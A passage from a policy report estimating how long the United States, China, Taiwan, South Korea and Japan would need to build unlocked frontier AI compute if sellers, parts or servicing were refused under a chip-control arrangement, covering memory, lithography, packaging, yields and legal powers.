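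American engineers could instead design an accelerator that doesn't need HBM. Intel has announced a chip for running finished models, Crescent Island, that uses ordinary low-power memory. Micron's Manassas plant makes an older kind of low-power memory that could deliver about 273 gigabytes per second to a processor with a 512-bit connection. To get as much data per operation as an H100, that processor should run at only about 80 trillion operations per second. The benchmark would then require 1.8 million of these processors, which would be difficult to run as one machine. Designing and producing the chip would take about two years, so this route is no faster than HBM. It would, however, depend less on a process that Micron has never run in the United States.

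A government would do better than either by stockpiling HBM stacks in advance. At an assumed price of $300 to $500 each, the 730,000 stacks for the fixed benchmark would cost $220 million to $365 million, a small fraction of the price of the cluster. After a refusal, the government would only have to make the processors and package them. Packaging would be the slower step, taking about a year.

### If they also stop parts and servicing

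In a full cut-off, the Arizona fab would have only its existing stock to work from. That might be enough for one batch of processors, because the 3,900 wafers for the benchmark need to get through only one three-month cycle, and engineers could take parts from some machines to keep others running. ASML also has a factory in San Diego and many service engineers in the United States, though it would presumably forbid them to help.

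The fab would struggle to keep running for much longer. Arizona imports many of its materials from Taiwan, and Japan makes most of the world's photoresist. Only one plant in the United States makes raw 300-millimetre wafers (James, 2026, *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion*). The plant, in Sherman, Texas, belongs to GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese company. Micron has put $500 million into it and signed a ten-year supply deal.

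China could also worsen the shortage. Observer cites a Reuters report that TSMC is looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth parts in case China restricts exports.

Memory would again determine the timeline, since Micron would now have to build its HBM line without foreign equipment and keep Manassas running for years without foreign service. Reaching the fixed benchmark would plausibly take three to five years, and the project could fail. A stockpile of HBM stacks would again help a lot, because the government would then need only the one batch of processors. The United States would be unable to reach the moving benchmark indefinitely, since the fabs' EUV machines would wear out and it can't make replacements.

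### What a president could order

All of these estimates assume that companies do what the government wants. The president's main tool for compelling them is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Its first title lets him require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before any others. He can also allocate materials and factory capacity. The third title lets the government lend money and promise to buy the output, which would help with a memory line that no company would build on its own. The act also protects companies from damages when they break other contracts to comply, so an American court probably wouldn't make Nvidia pay the keyholders.

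These powers work well when a company already makes the product. In April 2020 the government used the act to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors, which delivered them by around the end of August. But it had started work before the order and was building another company's existing design.

Unlocked accelerators would be harder for the government to order, because its rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Nvidia could argue that it supplies only locked chips. The penalty for wilfully disobeying is also small, at up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

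The act doesn't let the president take over a factory. A separate law on military procurement does, if a company refuses certain orders that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute in April 1952 without relying on such a law, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. If Congress had banned unlocked chips to carry out the control treaty, a president who ordered them anyway would be in a weaker position than Truman. He would probably need Congress to change the law first.

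The Truman case also suggests that if the government had a good legal argument, courts would delay it by months at most. American chip companies depend on Washington for export licences and contracts, and the government has owned about a tenth of Intel since 2025, so they seem unlikely to defy it openly. They are more likely to cooperate slowly, which would be hard to prove.

TSMC is the harder company to compel. Its Arizona subsidiary has to obey American law, but SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success* reports that 87% of TSMC's employees and over 90% of its capacity are in Taiwan. Taiwan's government could order the company to bring its engineers home and stop sending process data. Washington could seize the Arizona fab but would then have to run it without much of the staff. The president's emergency economic powers wouldn't solve this, because they are mostly for freezing foreign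 property and blocking transactions.

Washington has more influence through trade. Taiwanese and Korean fabs use American tools and design software, which the government could cut off in response. In January 2026 the United States tied a tariff cap of 15% on Taiwanese goods to at least $250 billion of new investment, according to HotHardware's *TSMC May Build 12 Arizona Chip Fabs And 4 Packaging Plants*. Threats of this kind could persuade Taiwan and South Korea to resume sales. They could fail if Taiwan and South Korea cared more about the control arrangement, or if other keyholders promised to compensate them for their losses.

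### Months or years

The table gives rough estimates for the fixed benchmark, assuming that companies cooperate and that the government has no stockpile.

| Condition | Refused at the end of 2026 | Refused in the early 2030s | Step that sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing sellers | 3 to 11 months | 3 to 11 months | New masks, then the production cycle |
| Refused sales | 2 to 3 years | 7 to 18 months | HBM now, masks and packaging later |
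| Full cut-off | 3 to 5 years, if at all | 1 to 2 years | HBM now, spare parts and materials later |

The column for the early 2030s is more realistic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that locked chips couldn't displace unlocked ones before the second half of 2030, even if work started now. By then Micron should be making advanced memory in Idaho, and Amkor and probably TSMC should be packaging accelerators in Arizona. These plants could easily be late, as TSMC's first Arizona fab was, but there are several years to spare. Control would then hold the United States back for months if sellers were willing, and for six months to two years otherwise. The delay would be longer on the moving benchmark, and perhaps permanent in a full cut-off.

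Even these times hold only if the locks cover almost every chip in the country. If the United States hosts three-quarters of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, it has nearly 13 million. With just over 1% of them left unlocked, it could meet the fixed benchmark on the first day.

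## How long would China be held back?

Unlike the United States, China could finish an accelerator without waiting for a new memory or packaging plant. But its best fabs depend on foreign machines. China could make enough unlocked chips on the machines it already owns about a decade before it could build such machines itself, and reports of Chinese breakthroughs often confuse the two timelines.

### What China makes now

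Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes most of their processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. That is six times the fixed benchmark and about three times the earlier rough estimate based on Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's.

The estimate comes from a model of how much memory Huawei can get, so it splits the total by memory type. The last column below is a separate calculation, in which an Ascend 950 counts as half an H100 and the 910C makes up the rest of Epoch AI's total.

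| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower than HBM, probably Chinese | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Without foreign memory, Huawei could still make about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. Other Chinese companies add to this. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, though Tom's Hardware warned that low yields could stop it. MetaX, a smaller designer, says that in May it began mass production of a chip made entirely on a domestic process, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* in Global Times, a state newspaper.

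All these chips would count as unlocked unless China had agreed to put locks in them and the other parties could verify this. A sixth of the Ascends made in 2026 would be enough to meet the fixed benchmark, so an arrangement that covered only Nvidia's chips would not stop China from reaching it. The estimates here assume a harder case for China, in which all its large clusters are locked, including those with Ascends, and Huawei has to start again.

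It would then need about 290,000 Ascend 950s. SMIC makes the processors for more than a million a year, so 290,000 is a little over three months of output. The AI company DeepSeek has announced plans to put 160,000 of the 950DT version in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews. That project alone would meet more than half of the benchmark.

The count assumes that Ascends reach the same 40% utilisation as H100s, which is generous. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), which summarises a paper from the publication The Substrate, adds that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training. At 30% utilisation, the cluster would need about 385,000 Ascends.

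### Large chips and low yields

TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, is more doubtful about SMIC's processors in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026). It found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, works for a Huawei phone processor, but doesn't think it is viable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger and yields would be low.

A standard formula shows how much size matters:

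Y = e^(−D × A)

Y is the yield, D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and A is the chip's area. If D is 0.24, a phone processor of 1.3 square centimetres would have a yield of 73%. The 910C has two processor chips of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and chips of that size would have a yield of only 20%.

Huawei seems to have taken this into account. The Ascend 950 has two smaller processor chips of about 4 square centimetres each, which would raise the yield to 38% in the same example. In *The $100 Billion Question*, TechInsights accepts that smaller chips joined by advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes.

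There seems to be no reliable public figure for SMIC's yield. *China AI Chips*, a blog post by the consultancy ChoZan, gives a reported yield of 20 to 40% for the 7 nm process but doesn't specify the chip size. The processors for 290,000 Ascends would take about 13,500 wafers at a 30% yield and about 20,000 at 20%. Such yields would hurt a company's profits, but a government could pay for the wasted silicon.

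Relying on DUV lithography makes the problem worse. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, lithography specialist Chris Mack says that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper when four or more are needed. Each extra exposure also has to line up with the patterns underneath, so small errors add up. Designers can leave more space around each feature, but the chip then gets bigger and fewer fit on a wafer.

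### Does China need high-bandwidth memory?

Memory is harder for China to get than processors. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM relies on supplies from two domestic makers, CXMT and XMC. Downing's report is more recent, so Epoch AI's figure may be too high.

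Prices also suggest a shortage. In September 2026 the Russian outlet CNews relayed a Reuters report that Chinese AI chips had become 20 to 50% more expensive within two months because HBM was scarce. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT and more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) for a 950PR. Both use the same processor, so most of the price difference presumably comes from the fast memory.

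CXMT probably has enough wafers. OhmyNews reports that CXMT planned to switch 20% of its DRAM capacity to HBM in 2026. Assuming CXMT starts 250,000 wafers a month, that would be 50,000 a month for HBM. Even at a yield of 20%, the memory for 290,000 950DTs would take about 120,000 wafers, or about two and a half months of HBM production. Stacking the chips is therefore more likely to be the difficulty.

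However, China may not need HBM for training. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, about half as much as an H100's, but its processor is also about half as fast. The two chips can therefore move similar amounts of data for every thousand 8-bit operations, 1.6 bytes on the 950PR and 1.7 on the H100. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a finished model reads a user's whole prompt at once. Like training, this stage requires a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data fetched.

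The United States would need about two years to design and produce an accelerator that doesn't use HBM, whereas Huawei already has one. Making 290,000 of them at a rate of 750,000 a year would take less than five months and cost about $3.5 billion. The main uncertainty is who makes the memory. Huawei describes it as its own HBM but hasn't named the manufacturer. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the memory is closer to the low-power type used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. If the memory comes from abroad, China would have to wait for Chinese HBM.

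### Foreign machines without foreign help

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. It can still buy one ASML immersion model capable of 7 nm production, the NXT:1980Di, though the Match Act would block these sales. China is therefore somewhere between a country with willing sellers and one that is refused sales.

Meeting the fixed benchmark would take few of these machines. If each of the 13,500 processor wafers needs 100 exposures, and a machine makes 150 exposures an hour for 80% of the time, the batch would take about 16 machine-months, so four machines could finish it in four months. Many of the 180 machines make memory or older chips, and some aren't precise enough for 7 nm. But if the fleet shrank by 30% a year without spare parts, about 60 machines would remain after three years.

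The machines would probably lose accuracy before they broke down. Exposures for a 7 nm chip have to line up to within a few nanometres, and ASML's engineers correct the machines as they drift. American Affairs reports that SMIC has been under pressure to push its foreign equipment to the limit for Huawei's designs, so it may have little margin for error.

China is learning to repair the machines itself. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a team of about 100 recent graduates who take apart components of DUV and EUV machines and try to put them back together, earning a bonus for each success. Older ASML machines still appear at auctions in China and could be a source of parts.

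In a full cut-off, photoresist could run out before the machines fail. AI Futures Project puts the Chinese share of photoresist for the main types of DUV lithography below 1%. Photoresist lasts only months in storage, so SMIC would have to finish its batch from existing stock or wait for Chinese producers to improve. One batch for the fixed benchmark looks feasible if the government gives it priority, but years of continuous production do not.

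### A forecast from ASML's history

China would need its own lithography machines to keep expanding after a refusal. In June 2026, AI Futures Project and The Substrate published the most detailed public forecast of when China will have them. They forecast when Chinese immersion DUV machines will make 7 nm chips and when Chinese EUV machines will make 5 nm chips, both in large-scale commercial production.

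The calculation adds the time that ASML or the wider industry needed to a comparable starting point in China:

Chinese milestone = Chinese starting year + (foreign milestone − foreign starting year)

For the industry-level method, the starting point is when each industry began working on the technology. The product-level method instead matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and counts forward from there. The forecasters set an early and a late date for each method:

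| Method and date | Foreign interval | Years | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | First research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | Toolmaker SMEE founded (2002) | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | ASML's first DUV tool (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first comparable tool (2011) | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | ASML's 2007 machines to its NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | 28 nm prototype (2025) | 2033 |
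| DUV, product, late | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | 28 nm prototype (2025) | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | American consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Made in China 2025 plan (2015) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | American consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Serious commercial effort (2021) | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | ASML's 2008 demonstration tool to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | EUV prototype (2025) | 2037 |
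| EUV, product, late | ASML's 2006 demonstration tool to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | EUV prototype (2025) | 2039 |

The DUV dates cluster around 2035, and the EUV dates run from the late 2030s into the 2040s. The forecasters treat these dates as a baseline to adjust for other evidence and argue that anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs a strong reason.

### How much can one company's history predict?

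Almost all of these estimates depend on ASML. The ranges look too narrow because each comes from only two choices of dates. For example, the Chinese state launched a second lithography programme in 2008 after an earlier one failed. Starting the 30-year interval then instead of at SMEE's founding would move the earliest industry-level date for DUV from 2032 to 2038. The methods also overlap, since most of the intervals end at the same moments in TSMC's history.

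The forecasters list many reasons why China could be faster. It can read how ASML solved the problems and avoid its dead ends, such as an early attempt to make EUV light from xenon instead of tin. Hackers can steal designs, and China can hire former ASML staff and salvage parts from old machines. AI could improve simulations and help write the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine needs. The third phase of the state's main chip fund is worth $48 billion, and Chinese demand could eventually exceed 100 machines a year.

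Their reasons for expecting slower progress mostly concern making the parts. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers. Zeiss and Trumpf led the world in optics and lasers before they worked on EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories. SMIC has less experience than TSMC had when it helped ASML improve its machines, so SMIC's engineers may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a wafer to fail. These problems probably matter more for EUV than for DUV, because stolen designs and public research help less with them.

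The DUV forecast may well overstate how long a refused government would have to wait. TSMC had to develop a 7 nm process as well as obtain suitable machines, whereas SMIC already has the process and needs a domestic machine that can run it. A government could also accept yields and speeds that no company would. If a Chinese machine ran at a quarter of the assumed speed and half as many chips worked, the fixed benchmark would take about 125 machine-months, or about 20 machines running for six months. China could possibly do this several years before large-scale commercial production.

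Rival predictions differ less than they appear to. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. AI Futures Project points out that ASML had pre-commercial EUV tools from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's EUV prediction is compatible with commercial production near 2040. His DUV prediction is harder to reconcile with the forecast, unless he means tools that can't yet make 7 nm chips at scale.

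Senior figures in the Chinese chip industry, including a co-founder of SMIC and leaders of the toolmaker Naura, want a trial 7 nm line that uses only domestic equipment by 2030, according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026). They report progress on lasers, optics and the stages that move the wafer, but say China still has to combine these into a working machine. They also call their industry "small, fragmented and weak". AI Futures Project thinks meeting their target would lead to large-scale production in the early 2030s, which is within its range.

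### The new DUV machines

In July 2026, a month after the forecast, Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). Some coverage mistook them for EUV machines. Aishengna has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the Huawei-linked firm behind the 28 nm prototype. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares those five machines a year with ASML's 130.

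The forecast is about large-scale production of 7 nm chips, and Aishengna has only started making machines, so the news does less to undermine the forecast than ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) suggests. Reuters' source says the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts add that a handful of machines doesn't show that the technology can align patterns and run reliably over thousands of wafers.

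The news can still be used to update the forecast. AI Futures Project expected China to mass-produce a machine similar to ASML's 2009 NXT:1950i in 2027. ASML took six years to go from that machine to the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC started 7 nm production three years later. If production of a similar machine started in 2026, the same intervals would put a Chinese equivalent of the NXT:1980Di in 2032 and 7 nm production with it in 2035, each one year earlier than the original product-level dates.

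SMEE has also made progress with simpler machines. The forecasters wrote that it had failed to break into the main stages of chip production. But in November 2026 SMEE said its dry machines, which are less precise than immersion ones, had processed more than 10 million wafers for leading Chinese fabs (Global Times, *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*). If this is true, Chinese fabs could use these machines for less demanding layers and save their ASML machines for the finest ones.

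### The EUV prototype and the light source

The EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters reported in December 2025 that it had not yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to get mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

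Even if the team succeeds by 2030, it will have made some chips on one machine that contains salvaged ASML parts and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001 and that the first commercial chips followed in 2019. At that pace, China would take until 2043 to get from its 2025 prototype to commercial chips. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, says a one-off demonstration is possible but a Chinese machine for high-volume manufacturing is unlikely within ten years.

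In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up from Tsinghua University, showed an EUV light source that produces more than 15 watts. About 90% of its components are domestic. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company needs another three to five years to commercialise it. ASML's production machines needed about 250 watts to expose around 125 wafers an hour. If both companies measure power at the same point, 15 watts would be enough for seven or eight wafers an hour. The light source also needs mirrors, stages and control systems before it can print anything.

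Chinese EUV chips could plausibly appear around 2030, but commercial production before the late 2030s would be surprising. The fixed benchmark doesn't depend on either, because SMIC can already make the necessary processors with DUV.

### Why the largest clusters are out of reach

The moving benchmark is much harder for China to meet. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives an overall lead in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's without foreign memory.

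Including the 950PR improves China's chances of catching up, but probably not by enough. Suppose China makes 500,000 H100-equivalents a year without foreign memory, doubles that output every year, and puts every new chip into one cluster. The cluster would reach 3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Meta's Hyperion is due to pass that level in January 2028, and the recent trend would put the largest site at about 16 million by that December. At the cost per unit of compute of Huawei's Horinger site, even a cluster matching today's Colossus 2 would cost about $140 billion, and it would draw around 4.6 GW.

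Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with each of the next two generations, and it has moved the next one, the Ascend 960DT, forward to early 2027, according to Global Times. But SMIC's processes are improving slowly, so Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from putting more silicon in each package. Each accelerator would then use more of SMIC's wafers.

### How long control would bind China

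If sellers were willing, China could buy the same unlocked Nvidia chips as the United States and would take about as long to rebuild its frontier AI compute. It also has the sites and electricity for the chips.

If foreign firms refused new sales at the end of 2026, the delay would depend on where the lock was. If it were in fuses, Huawei could divert chips already in production and reach the fixed benchmark in about six months. A full set of new masks could take another six months, followed by a production cycle of about six months and several more months to build up enough chips. If the 950PR's memory also turned out to be foreign, the total could reach two years.

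| Condition | Fixed benchmark, refused at the end of 2026 | Fixed benchmark, refused in the early 2030s | Moving benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing sellers | 3 to 11 months | 3 to 11 months | 6 to 15 months |
| Refused sales | 6 months to 2 years | 3 to 12 months | Probably not before the late 2030s |
| Full cut-off | 6 months to 2 years, or more than 5 years if the first batch fails | 3 months to 2 years | Probably not before the 2040s |

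In a full cut-off, China would have one good chance to reach the fixed benchmark before its photoresist ran out. If it failed, it might have to wait for domestic materials and DUV machines in the 2030s. By then its stocks and suppliers should be better, so the estimated range of delay is shorter for a later refusal.

If sales were refused at the end of 2026, China would reach the fixed benchmark sooner than the United States, which would need two to three years. American export controls have already pushed China to develop domestic memory, packaging and accelerators that can work without HBM.

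The dates for the moving benchmark assume that the largest clusters keep growing. If the keyholders used their control to stop that growth, the target would stay at Colossus 2's 1.475 million H100-equivalents. China could match that in roughly two to four years even if foreign firms refused new sales. A worldwide pause would therefore give China its best chance to catch up, unless the pause also covered Huawei's chips.

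## Could Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or Europe do it alone?

China has companies at every step of the chain, though none leads the world. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe each lead at one or two steps but have little or nothing at others. All four could pay for the fixed benchmark and supply its electricity. But they depend on the United States for defence, so a government that could rebuild might still decide not to try.

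### How long a fab runs without its suppliers

Fabs in all four places use foreign machines, so each place could keep making its chips for only a limited time after a full cut-off. No government has completely cut off a leading fab, so the evidence comes from partial cut-offs.

A new fab can fail within months of losing its foreign suppliers. In October 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker. The suppliers' engineers left within days, and Jinhua reportedly planned to halt production by March. But Jinhua had barely begun to make chips, so its staff had little experience of running the fab without help.

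YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash storage, did much better because its fab was already working. American toolmakers withdrew their staff in October 2022, and YMTC cut jobs and delayed a second plant. Yet by early 2025 it was selling a chip with nearly 300 layers, more than before the ban. But YMTC could still buy from some Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and it doesn't need EUV machines.

A fab can run out of materials before its machines wear out. In July 2019 Japan began to require licences for three chipmaking chemicals it sold to South Korea. Korean companies reportedly had one to three months of stock and rushed to find other suppliers. No fab stopped, but Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist after about five weeks. Untested substitutes are risky. Earlier that year, one bad batch of photoresist cost TSMC about $550 million in quarterly revenue.

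EUV machines are probably the weakest point. They make light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, which slowly dirties the mirror that collects the light, and technicians have to replace that mirror and other parts regularly. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. This was meant for a Chinese invasion, but the Dutch government could presumably order ASML to do it in a full cut-off.

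If the EUV machines stayed on, the fixed benchmark would need little of their time. A 4 nm process uses EUV for about 14 layers, so 3,900 processor wafers need about 55,000 exposures. At a cautious 100 exposures an hour, one machine could do this in 23 days. TSMC and Samsung each have dozens of machines, so either company could lose most of its machines and still finish. Keeping several hundred other steps accurate for three months would be harder.

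A reasonable guess is that an advanced fab could maintain normal output for one to three months, and a shrinking share of it for perhaps a year. A DUV-only fab might last several years if it could get materials. One batch for the fixed benchmark is therefore plausible in a full cut-off, but only where the fab, process and design already exist.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes and packages most of the world's AI processors. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports that all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity is on the island, and that the company has to fly wafers there from Arizona. It puts that capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts it at just over 106,000. These packaging wafers are the silicon bases that hold the processor and memory, and each fits about 28 H100s. Even at the lower figure, TSMC could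 package the whole fixed benchmark in a day and a half.

If Taiwan were refused permission, its government might not need to start any new wafers. Nvidia adds roughly 7 million H100-equivalents a year, and packaging and testing take one to two months, so at any moment plants in Taiwan hold unfinished Nvidia accelerators equivalent to about 600,000 to 1.2 million H100s. That is four to eight times the fixed benchmark. If the lock depends on fuses, Taiwan could seize these chips and finish them without the lock. If the lock is in the circuits, the processors would be useless, and Taiwan would have to change the masks without Nvidia's help.

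In that case, Taiwan would also need new memory, because it couldn't easily reuse stacks already attached to a locked processor. No Taiwanese company makes HBM in volume. Packaging plants keep some loose stacks in stock, and Micron makes advanced memory in Taichung. Taiwan could seize Micron's plant, just as Washington could seize TSMC's Arizona fab, but either government would have difficulty running the plant if the parent company withdrew its help.

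Taiwan also imports almost all its fuel. Natural gas supplies more than 40% of its electricity, and importers have to keep only about 11 days of gas in reserve, rising to 14 days in 2027. A blockade could stop the fabs long before worn parts would. But stopping tankers is far more aggressive than refusing to sell chip tools, and the three supply conditions don't include it. Without a blockade, electricity isn't much of a problem. An advanced wafer takes roughly 2 megawatt-hours to make, so Taiwan generates enough for the processor batch in about 15 minutes.

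If ASML disabled the EUV machines, Taiwan could fall back on Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process that uses only DUV. A benchmark cluster of A100s would use only about 1% of Taiwan's average electricity generation. The government would still have to obtain the HBM, and TSMC would need to have kept the masks and enough of the old production line.

Taiwan's chip designers mostly work for foreign customers. MediaTek helps Google with its TPUs, and Alchip has done layout work for Amazon's accelerators. Neither has its own frontier training chip, but their engineers could adapt someone else's design.

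Taiwan would need 6 to 12 months to rebuild frontier AI compute if sellers were willing. It hosts few AI clusters it could refill, so it would have to prepare a site, perhaps using a grid connection meant for a new fab. If sellers refused, it would need 6 to 18 months, depending mainly on the type of lock and the supply of memory. The range would be the same under a full cut-off if the first batch worked. If the first batch failed, Taiwan would have to replace foreign lithography, which would take well over a decade.

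### South Korea

South Korea has an accelerator, the Rebel100, whose processor, memory and packaging all come from domestic companies. The Seoul start-up Rebellions designed it. According to Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026), Samsung makes the four 320-square-millimetre processor chips on its 4 nm process and packages them with four stacks of HBM. At 600 watts, the Rebel100 performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than an H100. Rebellions planned to begin shipments in the second half of 2026, according to Wang's *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows* (2026).

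At 40% utilisation, the fixed benchmark would take about 144,000 Rebel100s. The table estimates the work involved using assumed capacities, because Samsung and SK Hynix don't publish theirs. For the processor, it uses the 80% yield that AsiaAI.FYI's *Samsung Targets 40% HBM Share by Q4 2026* (2026) gives for Samsung's 4 nm process.

| Step | Wafers for the fixed benchmark | Assumed wafers a month | Time at that rate |
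|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 4,000 | 20,000 | 6 days |
| Memory | 20,000 | 200,000 | 3 days |
| Packaging bases | 7,200 | 500 to 2,000 | 4 to 14 months |

Packaging is the slow step. South Korea can package chips, but on a far smaller scale than TSMC. To expand, Samsung would have to buy or convert equipment, and Tom's Hardware reports that packaging tools can now take eight months to arrive. If sellers refused, Samsung would have to convert equipment it already had.

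Samsung's troubles at 2 nm matter less, because the Rebel100 doesn't use that process and Samsung has been making 4 nm chips in volume for years. PhoneArena's *Reality check* (2026) put the 2 nm yield at about 55% in April, or 40% after losses in sorting and packaging. AsiaAI.FYI reported more than 70% in September, but it is a weak source and such a quick improvement would be remarkable.

Memory is South Korea's greatest strength. Samsung makes every part of its newest HBM, including the base chip at the bottom of each stack, which handles communication with the processor. It developed that chip on its own 4 nm process in about three months, according to Asia Today's *삼성 “HBM5 베이스다이에 2나노 적용*. SK Hynix relies on TSMC for the base chip in its newest HBM, but not in the older generation that suits the Rebel100. Clubic's *Cette start-up coréenne va casser les prix de l'IA* reports that Rebellions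 could switch from Samsung's memory to SK Hynix's without much trouble. Both memory makers own shares in Rebellions.

The main doubt is whether the Rebel100 can train a frontier model. Rebellions built it to run finished models, which requires less communication between chips than training does. Clubic reports that Rebel100 servers have one 800-gigabit network connection for eight accelerators, while Nvidia's have one for each. The largest announced system holds 1,024 accelerators, so the benchmark would require 141 such systems to work together. If utilisation fell to 20%, the cluster would need 289,000 chips and about 350 megawatts. Engineers could add network cards, but South Korea would have to find those cards and the switches abroad or take them from locked clusters. Engineers would also have to write and test much of the training software.

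FuriosaAI, another Seoul designer, is less useful to a refused government. Its RNGD chip uses memory from SK Hynix, but TSMC makes the processor, and moving the design to Samsung would probably take more than a year. Each chip performs 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so reaching the benchmark would take about 564,000 chips.

Rebellions might not stay independent either. *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia was discussing a deal with the company in August 2026. It would have been Nvidia's fourth deal in a year to license a company's technology and hire its staff. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Nvidia se rapproche de Rebellions, l’étoile montante coréenne* (2026) attributes some of Rebellions' foreign sales to its freedom from American quotas, a freedom it would lose if Nvidia bought it. A Korean government that cared about unlocked chips would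 have good reason to block such a sale, or at least to keep the design files and masks in the country.

At the end of 2026, South Korea is arguably closer to making a complete accelerator domestically than the United States, which still lacks domestic HBM production and relies on Taiwan for most packaging. South Korea's parts are also better than China's, but China makes far more accelerators, has trained large models on them and is developing its own lithography machines. South Korea can make a whole accelerator, but it could not build the factory on its own because it imports its EUV machines, most other advanced tools, its design software and many of its chemicals.

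With willing sellers, South Korea could refill existing sites with Nvidia chips in 3 to 12 months. If sellers refused at the end of 2026, it would need 9 to 24 months, mostly to expand chip packaging and get networked inference chips to train models reliably. If they refused in the early 2030s, it would probably need 6 to 15 months. A full cut-off would add little to these times if the first batch of chips succeeded, but South Korea might never be able to make a second batch.

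South Korea may not need to make any of these chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 accelerators to the government and Korean companies. Less than a quarter of them would meet the fixed benchmark if they were B300-class and remained unlocked.

### Japan

Japan is strong in chipmaking tools and materials but has not run a leading logic fab of its own for about two decades. The government is trying to change this through Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that has one fab, in Chitose, Hokkaido. Its 2 nm process comes from IBM. More than 150 Rapidus engineers went to New York to learn it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. The fab made working transistors in July 2025.

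Making a working circuit from these transistors has been harder. Rapidus was supposed to produce functioning SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, by the summer of 2026. DonanımHaber's *Japonya'nın 2 nm çip hedefi tehlikede*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the company had not done so by November and was also struggling with dust in its cleanroom. An accelerator needs a process that can make SRAM. An H100 has 50 megabytes of it in its main cache alone, which takes about 2.5 billion transistors at six per bit.

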